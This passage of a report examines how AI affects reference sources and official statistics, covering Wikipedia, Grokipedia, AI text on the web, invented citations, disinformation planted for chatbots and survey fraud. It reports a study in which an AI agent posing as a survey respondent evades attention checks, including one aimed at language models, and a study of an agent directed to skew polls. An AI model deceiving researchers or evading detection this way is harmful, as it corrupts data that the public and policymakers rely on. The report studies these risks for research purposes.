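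The 8 percent figure depends on telling people from bots. The Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic in May and June 2025, improved its detection, and found that much of the traffic came from bots built to pass as human. If similar bots went unnoticed in 2024, the real fall was smaller than 8 percent.

So far AI's effect on editing seems limited. Song and colleagues' review of earlier research describes muted effects on editing and mixed effects on Wikipedia's readership that vary by topic. Recruitment also doesn't depend only on casual visitors, since Wiki Education says its courses supply about 19 percent of new active editors on the English edition. But a shortage of new readers could take years to reduce the number of experienced editors.

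Since 2021 the Foundation has sold AI companies and others fast, reliable access to its content through Wikimedia Enterprise. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as others. These companies are paying for convenience, because anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text free of charge if they follow its licence. A company can still copy the pages itself, but this costs the Foundation money. In April 2025 it reported that bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. Most of the Foundation's income still comes from donations.

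### Political pressure and an AI-written rival

Governments can put pressure on the Foundation or try to identify Wikipedia's volunteer editors, though they can't dismiss them. In April 2025 the acting US attorney in Washington, Ed Martin, questioned the Foundation's tax-exempt status and accused it of letting foreign actors spread propaganda. In August two Republican members of Congress opened an inquiry into organised bias, including bias against Israel, and asked for information that could identify particular editors. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Want to Help You Catch AI Writing* describes the inquiry as part of a campaign over claims of antisemitism. In 2024 an Indian court ordered the Foundation to take down an article about a lawsuit against it, and India's Supreme Court overturned the order the following year.

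The critics have a point about organised editing. In January 2025 Wikipedia's own arbitrators banned eight editors from working on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The Croatian edition was a worse case, because a group of nationalist administrators controlled it for most of the 2010s and slanted its account of the Second World War. Page histories were public throughout, but the administrators who could have acted on them were the ones responsible. Naming editors would be a poor remedy, because it would also frighten off volunteers who correct such articles.

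Elon Musk's company xAI launched an alternative to Wikipedia in October 2025 called Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, Grok. Readers can only suggest changes. In principle, a model can apply one standard to every article and doesn't depend on whichever volunteers are most persistent. But xAI controls that standard, and readers cannot overrule the company as Wikipedia's editors can overrule one another.

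Two studies from 2025 compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia. In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi matched 1,800 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were usually longer, with fewer references per word. In *What Did Elon Change?*, Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis examined nearly all of Grokipedia and found much of it highly derivative of Wikipedia, though less so for politicians and controversial subjects. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, with dozens of citations to the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront and the conspiracy site Infowars. The editors' list is not a neutral standard for judging a rival, but ratings by outside researchers gave a similar result.

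Neither study measured which encyclopedia is more often right. For a checker, Grokipedia's origins are a problem even where it is accurate. Comparing Grok's answers with Grokipedia is *circular verification*, which means checking a claim against a source that derives from the same model. Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia also adds little where Grok took the article from Wikipedia.

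## AI-generated text in the sources used for checking

Most web pages don't say whether a model wrote them, so a checker may unknowingly test a chatbot's claim against text that a chatbot wrote. Anyone who compares Grok's answers with Grokipedia can at least see that both come from xAI.

1. Someone asks a chatbot for the date, and it wrongly answers 1987.
2. That person runs a travel site and puts the answer in an article on Norland's history.
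3. A search engine adds the article to its index.
4. Another user gets the same answer from the chatbot and runs it through an automatic fact-checker, which finds the article and labels the claim "supported".
5. A third person cites the article, and the wrong date now has two sources.

Step 4 is circular verification, because the article derives from the claim the fact-checker is testing. If two travel sites had each got the date from the chatbot, neither article would derive from the other, but both would repeat the chatbot's mistake.

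The toaster hoax on Wikipedia spread through a similar loop, but it needed a persistent student and several careless journalists. A chatbot can give thousands of people the same wrong answer, and any of them may publish it in good faith.

Suppose a checker thinks a chatbot's claim is equally likely to be true or false, then finds a page that supports it. If such pages support true claims 90 percent of the time and false ones 10 percent of the time, the odds that the claim is true rise to 9 to 1. Two more pages with independent information would raise the odds to 729 to 1 (9³), but if those pages copied the first, the odds would stay at 9 to 1. If the first page also copied the chatbot, all three pages would support the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds would still be even.

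### How much of the web contains AI text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) estimated that in August 2026, about 24 percent of the web pages that an automatic crawler can reach contained text that AI had generated or edited.

The researchers used 71 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl had saved since January 2019. They ranked websites by their links from other sites, giving more weight to links from well-linked sites. From each snapshot they took the roughly 900 top-ranked sites, most of which a random sample would have missed, and a random selection of the others. They then drew random pages from each site and kept those with at least 500 characters of text, which left 5,118,347 pages. They weighted the results to match the actual mix of pages on the web.

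Programs that detect AI writing make two kinds of mistake, and the researchers estimated both. Pages from before 2022 contain almost no AI text, so nearly every page flagged from those years is a false alarm. The main detector flagged 4.5 percent of the old pages in English and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. To find out how much AI text it missed, they ran it on collections of text known to come from AI. It caught about 72.5 percent of the fully AI-written English texts but only 36 percent of those in other languages. A simplified version of their correction is:

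true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the detector flags 21 percent of a set of English pages, the true share is (21 − 4.5) ÷ (72.5 − 4.5), or about 24 percent. The researchers' own model also lets the error rates vary with page length and site type.

| Pages | Estimated share with AI text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| All pages | about 24% |
| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
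| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |

The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before. Almost four fifths of the increase since the end of 2021 came from the less central sites, which belong mainly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A checker will therefore seldom find AI text when looking up an unemployment rate on a government site, but may find little else when looking for information about a village mayor.

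The researchers give a range of 22.9 to 24.4 percent for the overall share, which is probably too narrow. They cross-checked English pages with a second detector, but they estimate that it did hardly better than chance on those pages. The result therefore depends heavily on how much AI text the main detector misses. If the main detector catches only 60 percent of AI text on real websites, the true share in the example above would be about 30 percent. The study also leaves out most social media, short posts and anything behind a login.

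### AI-written does not mean false

Visokay and colleagues measured how people produced the text, not whether it was accurate. A correct summary of the latest jobs figures counts as AI text if a statistician asks a model to tidy it up, while the toaster hoax would not, because a person wrote it.

A checker mainly needs to know where a page's information came from. If the author gave a model a table and asked for a summary, the page contains the table's information, perhaps with mistakes. If the author only typed a question, the page contains what the model produced from its training or found elsewhere, and it is no use for checking the same model. An AI-text detector can't distinguish between these two pages. It also can't identify an article that a person wrote after getting all the facts from a chatbot.

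Removing every AI-written page from a checker's search results would therefore discard many accurate pages and still let circular evidence through.

### When a model finds its own answers

Many chatbots now search the web before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated what happens if the search keeps finding articles based on the chatbot's earlier answers.

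The researchers began each run with a question, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI search summaries had cited when answering it. A model answered the question ten times using those pages, and the researchers had it expand one of its answers into an online article. In the most realistic version, they added the article to the original pages, and a search tool picked the ten most relevant passages for the next round. In other versions, the model's articles replaced the original pages, either one at a time or all at once.

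A run counted as collapsed when all ten answers listed the same names or, for questions that didn't ask for a list, when every pair of answers compared had essentially the same meaning. By the end, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6 percent) had collapsed. About 8 percent had already collapsed before the model saw any of its own articles. Runs without such articles showed only ordinary variation between answers.

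For the Twitch question, the first ten answers differed, and one streamer, xQc, appeared in half of them. Five rounds later, all ten answers named the same people, including xQc but not Ninja, whom the early answers had often mentioned. When the researchers repeated the simulation, it ended with different names, so the final list depended partly on chance.

One reason for the collapse is that the models cited their own articles four to five times as often as the original pages, partly because their articles answered the question more directly. But even among pages that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the models cited their own nearly three times as often. They showed no such preference for AI-written pages in general.

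The simulations provide limited evidence about fact-checking. The researchers chose open-ended questions and left out factual ones, because answers to a question with one correct answer ought to be the same. GPT-5.2 also rated the models' articles and the original pages as equally accurate, so the simulations show answers becoming less varied but not less accurate. The runs included no new human-written pages, although people would keep publishing them in reality. Druck and Smith acknowledge that they haven't shown a collapse on the actual web.

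Models' preference for their own writing may carry over to fact-checking. If a chatbot favours an article based on its own answer, it might accept the travel site's 1987 over a historian's 1993. To test this, researchers could give a model one of its own articles with a wrong answer alongside other pages with the right one. Druck and Smith suggest a similar experiment but have not yet run it.

They also examined the pages that ChatGPT actually cited when it answered their questions. A detector classed 38.9 percent of these pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7 percent in June. Unlike those of Visokay and colleagues, these figures are not corrected for the detector's mistakes. They also come mostly from questions that compare products, businesses or people. In June, the share was 45.8 percent for these questions and 27.5 percent for others.

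Both researchers work for Graphite Growth, a search-marketing firm that companies pay to make their brands more visible in search results and AI answers. Graphite therefore benefits when people worry about what chatbots cite. Its business also explains why the researchers chose "what is the best…" questions, which marketers most want a chatbot to answer in their clients' favour. The figures are weak evidence of what ChatGPT cites when someone asks for an unemployment rate.

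### Citations of papers that do not exist

Invented citations are the best-measured case of AI errors entering the published record, because it is much easier to check whether a paper exists than to find out how many web pages contain AI errors.

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent paper in 2023, one in 458 did in 2025, and one in 277 did in the first seven weeks of 2026. Altogether, the audit found 4,046 such citations in 2,810 papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of these papers remained uncorrected.

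Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references. The references came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. Some real references fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as normal and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

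Both studies show a steep rise in invented citations, but their numbers differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained 8,140 in August 2025, about twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found there in more than three years. The audit found fewer partly because it checked only references with an identification number, which many invented references probably lack. But the higher estimate could include some real sources if authors have started to cite more works that the databases don't cover. The true number is probably somewhere between the two.

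Neither study proves that AI invented any particular citation. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) points out that some could come from deliberate fraud, including by companies that sell fake papers. But AI is still the most likely main cause. Zhao and colleagues found more invented citations in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI, and in fields where researchers use AI more.

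Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented citations among many real ones, which makes the invented ones hard to notice. Zhao and colleagues compared papers that arXiv accepted with 30,981 that it rejected, and estimate that 78.8 percent of the invented citations in submissions get past its moderators. The moderators don't set out to check reference lists. Journals are supposed to review papers thoroughly, but they did no better. When the researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers to publication, 85.3 percent of the citations they could not match remained in the published versions.

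### How an invented paper gets a database entry

Scholarly search engines build part of their catalogue from reference lists. If several papers cite an old book that isn't online, Google Scholar can still list it, which is useful to readers. The same process can also create an entry for a paper that never existed.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) gives the example of a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at a leading conference on language processing. The conference had no such paper, but at least two real papers cited it. An author who finds an entry like this may copy it into a reference list without using AI, which makes the citation look even better supported.

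This also weakens researchers' tests for invented citations. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar listed several papers citing the same title. This sensibly avoids accusing authors who cite obscure books, but an invented title also passes once a few papers have copied it. The researchers found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. Retraction data can't solve the problem because invented papers were never published and so can't be retracted.

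A database can also make a correct citation look wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references, all in computing-education papers, whose listed authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's database had garbled the reference.

Automatic tools don't yet handle these problems well. Badalova and Mayr tried five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were sound. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms caught 18 of the 33 faulty references. At the same rates, in a batch of 1,000 references that included four invented ones, it would catch about two of the invented ones and wrongly flag about 280 real ones. These rates are rough because the test used only three documents, but a person would still have to check every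 warning.

Invented sources are easier to prevent while the model is still writing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten chatbots and research agents from 2025 or earlier gave as sources. Depending on the system, between 3 and 13 percent of the addresses didn't work and had never appeared in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so they had probably never existed, though a few may have been real pages that were never archived. When three models were allowed to use a small program that tests whether an address works, their share of broken links fell from between 5 and 16 percent to less than 1 percent.

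A working link doesn't prove that the page supports the claim, as Wiki Education's staff found when they checked the sources of flagged Wikipedia articles.

### arXiv limits submissions

arXiv has responded with two new rules. The first, from May 2026, lets it suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a model wrote. CERN Courier (2026) lists citations of non-existent papers among the examples, along with instructions the model left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts support the rule but doubt that arXiv can enforce it on so many papers.

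On 1 October arXiv also limited everyone to two submissions a month. Writing on arXiv's behalf, Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that AI has removed the practical limit on how fast people can write papers. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and the September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

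Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how much time the moderators have. Researchers who use AI well can now finish real studies much faster, and even a rejected paper counts towards their limit of two. This is a serious drawback, but arXiv can't accept everything, because readers rely on it to exclude papers that are not research. Accepting more papers than anyone can look at would also make the record less useful for checking.

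The cap may not reduce submissions much. The blogger telescoper (2026) notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large team can take turns submitting.

The monthly limit on submissions is even less likely to stop invented citations, because Zhao and colleagues found them thinly spread over many papers, often by authors who had published little before. Someone who submits one paper a year with one invented reference will never reach the limit. The threat of suspension should work better, because it gives every author a reason to look up each reference before submitting.

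### Planting false stories for chatbots to find

Some people publish falsehoods on purpose, possibly so that chatbots will repeat them. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because few people visit the sites, the group suggested that they were intended for the programs that collect text for AI models.

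In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It put three questions to them on each claim: a neutral one, one that assumed the claim was true, and one from a user who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33 percent of their 450 answers and corrected it in 48 percent. In most of the rest they gave no answer. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, reported that four chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in about 18 percent of their answers on the war in Ukraine. That figure includes state media of every kind, so it doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence alone.

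However, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, a paper by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published in August 2025 by the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found little evidence that the network had manipulated language models. In a small test of four chatbots, only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent cited the network, usually with a warning that the information was disputed or unverified. The paper argues that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered, because a search finds little else.

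The difference between 33 and 5 percent comes partly from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and two thirds of its questions pushed the chatbot towards a false answer, so ordinary users would probably see far fewer errors. A chatbot that repeats a claim may also have got it elsewhere, and only 56 of the 450 answers linked to one of the network's sites. NewsGuard sells data on false claims to AI companies, so it has an interest in the result. Alyukov and colleagues' test, however, was too small to rule out that planting works on particular subjects. Both tests used chatbots from 2025, and current ones may screen their sources better.

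People who plant false claims can also take advantage of gaps in news coverage. In NewsGuard's test, six of the ten chatbots repeated a false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Truth Social had never been available in Ukraine, so reliable news organisations had no reason to write about a ban before the rumour began. The same gap exists for any invented event, at least until a fact-checker publishes a correction.

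Better coverage can close such a gap only after the story has started to spread. Until then, an automatic fact-checker that accepts any matching page will label the claim "supported", while one that accepts only reliable publishers will find nothing. Finding nothing is the right result, as long as the program reports a lack of evidence and doesn't fall back on the next page it finds.

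## AI in survey answers and in the delivery of statistics

People can plant false information in surveys as well as on the web, and AI agents can now write convincing survey answers. AI also affects statistics after publication, because a growing number of readers get them from a chatbot instead of from the office that produced them.

### An agent that passes as a survey respondent

Many academic studies and opinion polls use an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who sign up with a company to answer online questionnaires for pay. Researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch bots and careless respondents.

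In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested whether such checks would stop an AI agent running on OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini. The agent passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent typed 17 every time.

The AI's answers also fitted the person it was pretending to be. It named 95.5 percent of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30 percent when posing as someone without a high-school diploma. Someone reading the completed questionnaires would have little reason to reject them.

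Westwood also showed that an agent can follow instructions to distort a poll. If 48 percent of real people support a policy, and 50 of the 1,000 answers to a poll come from agents that always support it, the poll will show a false majority of 50.6 percent in favour (0.95 × 48 + 5).

### How often it happens

The experiment showed that an agent can complete a survey undetected, but did not measure how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that getting into a well-run panel is much harder than passing one set of checks. Panel companies follow each account over time, examine the device it uses and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Westwood did not test whether an agent could go undetected for months under this monitoring. The journal that published the original study rejected the reply in May 2026.

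A separate study by the panel company Prolific looked for AI answers in real surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection program flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies, but about 16 percent of 400 answers from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly of poor quality, whereas chatbots the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people, so the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

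In a trial, the program correctly classified all 125 questionnaires completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 124 human questionnaires, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.4 percent, enough to account for every flag at the 12 companies, but not for those at Mechanical Turk. The trial also used only five AI systems, so the program might miss an agent built to avoid detection. The study recruited people with good records on their panels, and less selective surveys may receive a larger share of AI answers.

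Prolific sells access to survey participants and would lose business if researchers stopped trusting online panels. One of its employees worked on both the study and the reply to Westwood. Prolific has not released its program and Westwood has withheld his code, so other researchers can't test the program, rerun his experiment or settle the dispute. Both have an obvious reason for secrecy, since publication could help fraudsters.

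For now, dishonest people are probably a bigger problem than AI agents in online surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes researcher Leib Litman's evidence of a global trade in filling out surveys for money. Much of what looked like bot activity came from people abroad who spoke little English. An AI agent could do the same work faster and in better English, so the low rates of agent use found so far may not last.

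### Why official surveys are harder to infiltrate

Anyone can apply to join an opt-in panel, and one person may be able to open several accounts. In an official household survey, by contrast, the statistical office draws a random sample of addresses and contacts the people who live there. The US unemployment survey includes only about one household in 2,000, so a fraudster is very unlikely to be chosen and, if chosen, could falsify only one household's answers. Many official surveys also use interviewers, whom a fraudster would have to fool in conversation.

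This protection against outsiders doesn't stop a selected household from asking a chatbot to fill in the form. That will become easier as more official surveys move online, which the UK's new labour force survey has already done. In a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3 percent of participants from Prolific said they had used AI to answer free-text questions. The risk is smaller for a question like "did you do any paid work last week?", because answering it takes less effort than delegating it. In most official surveys, people who don't respond are still a much greater source of error.

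### Replacing the respondents with a model

Some researchers have tried replacing survey respondents with an AI model. They ask the model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old nurse in Ohio, repeat this for many other people, and analyse the answers like those from a real survey.

In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT, using the characteristics of people who had taken part in a US election survey. They compared regression coefficients, which estimate how one thing, such as age, relates to another, such as liking a political party, when other factors stay the same. The OECD reports that 48 percent of the coefficients differed significantly from those based on human answers, and that a third of these, or about one in six of all the coefficients, had the opposite sign. An analyst might therefore have concluded that older people liked a party less than younger people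 did when they actually liked it more.

That version of ChatGPT is several generations old, but later models have shown similar weaknesses. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave models detailed information about real people and asked the models to predict those people's answers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the predictions varied less than the real answers.

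Westwood's agent also exaggerated the differences between groups. Its answers reported home ownership in 94.3 percent of trials when it was assigned an age over 65, and in none when it was assigned an age under 30. More than a third of US households headed by someone under 35 own their homes. Westwood wanted plausible individual answers and was not trying to reproduce the population, so this isn't a fair test of simulated surveys. But it does show that a model can produce believable answers for each individual that, taken together, badly misrepresent the population.

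Current models may imitate people better, but no model can work out from old text how many people lost their jobs last week. Checking a chatbot's claims about public opinion against simulated respondents could also be circular, because both may rely on the same model. The OECD considers simulation suitable for exploration, such as anticipating what users of a statistical office will ask for, but not for representing the public.

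### How a figure loses its context

A correct statistic can become misleading on its way to the reader. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in March 2027 whether the United States is losing jobs, and the chatbot finds an old news article about BLS's first estimate for November 2026.

| Where the figure appears | What the text says | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| BLS release | By a first estimate, which BLS will revise, employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026 | Nothing |
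| News article | Employers cut 6,000 jobs last month, according to BLS | The revision note |
| Passage the chatbot retrieves | The same sentence, without the article's date | The reference period |
| Chatbot's answer | Employers cut 6,000 jobs last month | The source |

The reader will think the figure describes February 2027. By then BLS will have revised the November estimate twice and published figures for three later months, but the answer gives the reader no reason to look for them.

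Something similar may have happened in a real test from June 2025, described in Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). The testers asked several chatbots how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. ONS gives 4.9, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.4 percent. ChatGPT differed only on the first two quarters, answering 5.0 and 0.1 percent. ONS appears to have revised its figures for those quarters at some point after 2018, and another of its pages still shows different numbers, so ChatGPT may have given figures that were once correct. Microsoft's Copilot got all four wrong, then all four right when the testers repeated the question.

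AI systems don't always record this context even in their own notes. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had GPT-5 estimate economic indicators before their official release and briefly explain each estimate. GPT-5 named a statistical agency in only 56.2 percent of 7,078 explanations and specified which version of the data it had used in 12.1 percent. These were short working notes, so answers written for readers might include more.

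### How accurate chatbots are on official statistics

The accuracy of a chatbot's figures depends heavily on the country and on whether the chatbot can look them up. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 100 questions about population and health for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, without letting them look anything up. In English, the three strongest models were right 66 to 79 percent of the time about the UK and US, but none of the eight scored above 31 percent on Nigeria in any language.

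The models also did worse in most Nigerian languages than in English, but that explains little of the gap. Scores hardly changed when the researchers asked questions in Nigerian languages and let the models answer in English, because the models mostly lacked the figures.

Claude Opus 5 answered questions about all 54 African countries. Its answers were correct about 98 percent of the time on politics and 96 percent on culture, but only 26 percent on statistics. Someone who gets correct answers about a country's leaders and landmarks might reasonably trust a chatbot on child mortality too, but the number it gives would usually be wrong.

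The Nigerian results are narrower than they appear because 81 of the 100 answers come from one report, the country's 2024 Demographic and Health Survey. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn such figures poorly because the figures appear mainly in PDF tables, while training data is mostly prose. If so, letting a model search the tables should help more than training it on more text.

Even so, supplying the right document isn't always enough. In *StatGPT*, a paper for the IMF, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for the growth rates of seven large economies from 2018 to 2025, as given in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Its answers were 34 percent correct when the researchers repeated the request within one conversation, 17 percent in separate conversations, and 14 percent when they loaded the report itself, according to results quoted by the economics blog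 Conversable Economist (2026).

The researchers tried this only five times, which is too few to conclude that the report made ChatGPT worse. They also don't say in the blog which version of ChatGPT they used, and current ones may do much better. Chatbots can do well on other recent facts. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), they averaged 88.1 percent on questions about emerging news.

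A model can also write a program that requests the figure directly from a statistical office. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 questions about Eurostat's data, each of which named the dataset to use. The model answered every question three times under each of four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the data selection, numbers, unit and layout were all right.

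| What the model had | Answers exactly right |
|---|---|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8% |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1% |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7% |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7% |

The description helped because a dataset can contain many similar series. The model chose the wrong data, such as the wrong age group or measure, in 39 of 90 answers without the description and in only 4 with it. The model tried again only when a program failed to run or produced unusable output, and error messages made no difference to the final score.

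About a fifth of the programs that ran under the best two conditions still gave a wrong answer without warning. Most of these failures involved the unit or the layout. Unit errors are more likely to matter to a reader. For example, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 5 percent is an increase of 1 percentage point, or 25 percent, and a chatbot that confuses the two will badly mislead people.

Some of the model's apparent errors were caused by the test. In an earlier run, Necula had not told the model how to label rankings and units, and then marked it down when its labels differed from the expected ones. Fixing the instructions raised the score with error messages from 53.3 to 76.7 percent.

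### What "AI-ready" data means

Statistical agencies increasingly talk about making their data "AI-ready". In practice this means publishing each figure with its context in a form that software can read, so that a program doesn't have to work it out from a web page or a PDF. For imaginary Norland's revised growth figure, a record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example | Mistake it helps to prevent |
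|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier | A code for this series that never changes | Mixing up two similar series |
| Definition | Growth in GDP on the previous quarter, after inflation | Using growth over a year |
| Reference period | April to June 2026 | Giving the figure for another quarter |
| Value and unit | 0.4 percent | Confusing percent with percentage points |
| Revision flag | Published in September 2026, replaces 0.6 percent | Repeating the first estimate |
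| Source and query address | The statistical office, with a link for software | Copying the number from an old article |

The query address leads to an application programming interface (API), which lets a program request exactly the figures it needs. Many offices already have one, and since the early 2000s they have shared a standard, SDMX, for describing and exchanging statistics. A newer standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets chatbots connect to outside tools and databases. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* programme is working on this kind of access to its development data.

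The IMF's own tool, also called StatGPT, uses a language model only to turn a question into a query, and the number comes from the official database. Tebrake and colleagues write that users therefore get the exact published figure "every time". This removes copying errors and invented numbers, but the model can still query the wrong series, as Claude Sonnet 5 often did before it had a description of the codes. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) shows that a request can also be ambiguous, since "growth and inflation indicators" could refer to many series from some 20 providers. No database can determine which series the user meant, so the chatbot should sometimes ask.

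### Who is doing this work

In November 2026 the OECD (2026) announced a comprehensive update of its statistical quality framework. The framework sets out how the OECD will protect the quality and credibility of its statistics as AI changes how people produce, find and use them. It covers only the OECD's own figures, so it can't require AI companies to show revision notes. In July the OECD had urged national statistical offices to take on a broader role and monitor how their statistics change after release.

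*AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe), a paper from the US Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, proposes that agencies agree on best practice for APIs and for the descriptions that accompany their data. A side event at the UN Statistical Commission's 2026 session, *(Part 2) Friday Seminar on Emerging Issues* (2026), covered how to make data "machine-understandable" and how to govern them. Jun (2026) reported in *Data ministry explores AI-friendly global data standards with OECD, ADB* that South Korea's statistics ministry brought together more than 80 experts from 25 countries in September.

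Most of this is still being planned, and it depends on companies that statistical offices don't control. An office can attach a revision flag to every figure, but the chatbot's developer decides whether readers see it. Kroese therefore recommends that offices work directly with AI developers. The OECD warns that if people have to pay for the most reliable assistants, many could lose practical access to official statistics, even if the statistics stay free in principle.

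### Whether readers will trust the figures

Nobody yet knows whether people trust a statistic more or less when a chatbot delivers it. The OECD sees reasons for both. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar figure in plain language and answer questions about it, which may make people more willing to believe the figure. But if the chatbot doesn't name the statistical office that produced the figure, people lose a reason to trust it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same figure with and without a chatbot, and with and without the name of the office.

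More trust would be good only if the figures were right. A Nigerian reader would be worse off trusting figures a chatbot gives from memory as much as those from the country's own survey.

Whether chatbots name their sources could also affect how well statistical offices can collect data. Kroese argues that people are more likely to answer surveys when they know what a statistical office does and how it handles their information. If people get the unemployment rate from a chatbot that doesn't say where it came from, fewer of them may see why they should answer an interviewer's questions about their work.

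## What keeps reference data reliable

A chatbot's citation helps the reader only if the source is reliable. Laws and institutions can protect a statistical office from political interference and press it to do good work. Archives and digital fingerprints help outsiders notice when a record changes or disappears.

### European, UK and US rules compared

Statistical offices in the European Union, the UK and the United States all announce the dates of their main releases in advance, but their other protections differ.

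| Safeguard | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on dismissal | A government's reasons for dismissing the head of its statistical office must not compromise professional independence | The King appoints the National Statistician on the prime minister's advice, and the office answers to Parliament through a board | The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) serves four years "unless sooner removed" |
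| Politicians' early access | Offices should limit, justify and publicise it | Up to 24 hours in England, but the Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped giving it in 2017 | The president's economic advisers see the jobs figures the day before |
| Regulator | An advisory board reports each year on compliance | The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) accredits statistics and challenges misuse | None; a chief statistician in the president's budget office sets standards |
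| Outside audit | The EU inspects deficit and debt figures and can fine governments | Parliamentary inquiries and commissioned reviews | Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office |
| Funding | Each country decides | Treasury spending reviews | Congress, every year |

The EU's rules are the strongest on paper. A 2009 regulation, tightened in 2015, makes the head of each national statistics office solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. It also forbids the head to take instructions from the government. The UK's rules come mainly from the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007. US protections are scattered among laws, regulations, White House directives and the policies of individual departments.

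### Terms of office

A fixed term should let the head of a statistical office publish bad news without losing the job. President Trump was able to dismiss BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer about 18 months into her four-year term because the law setting that term includes the words "unless sooner removed".

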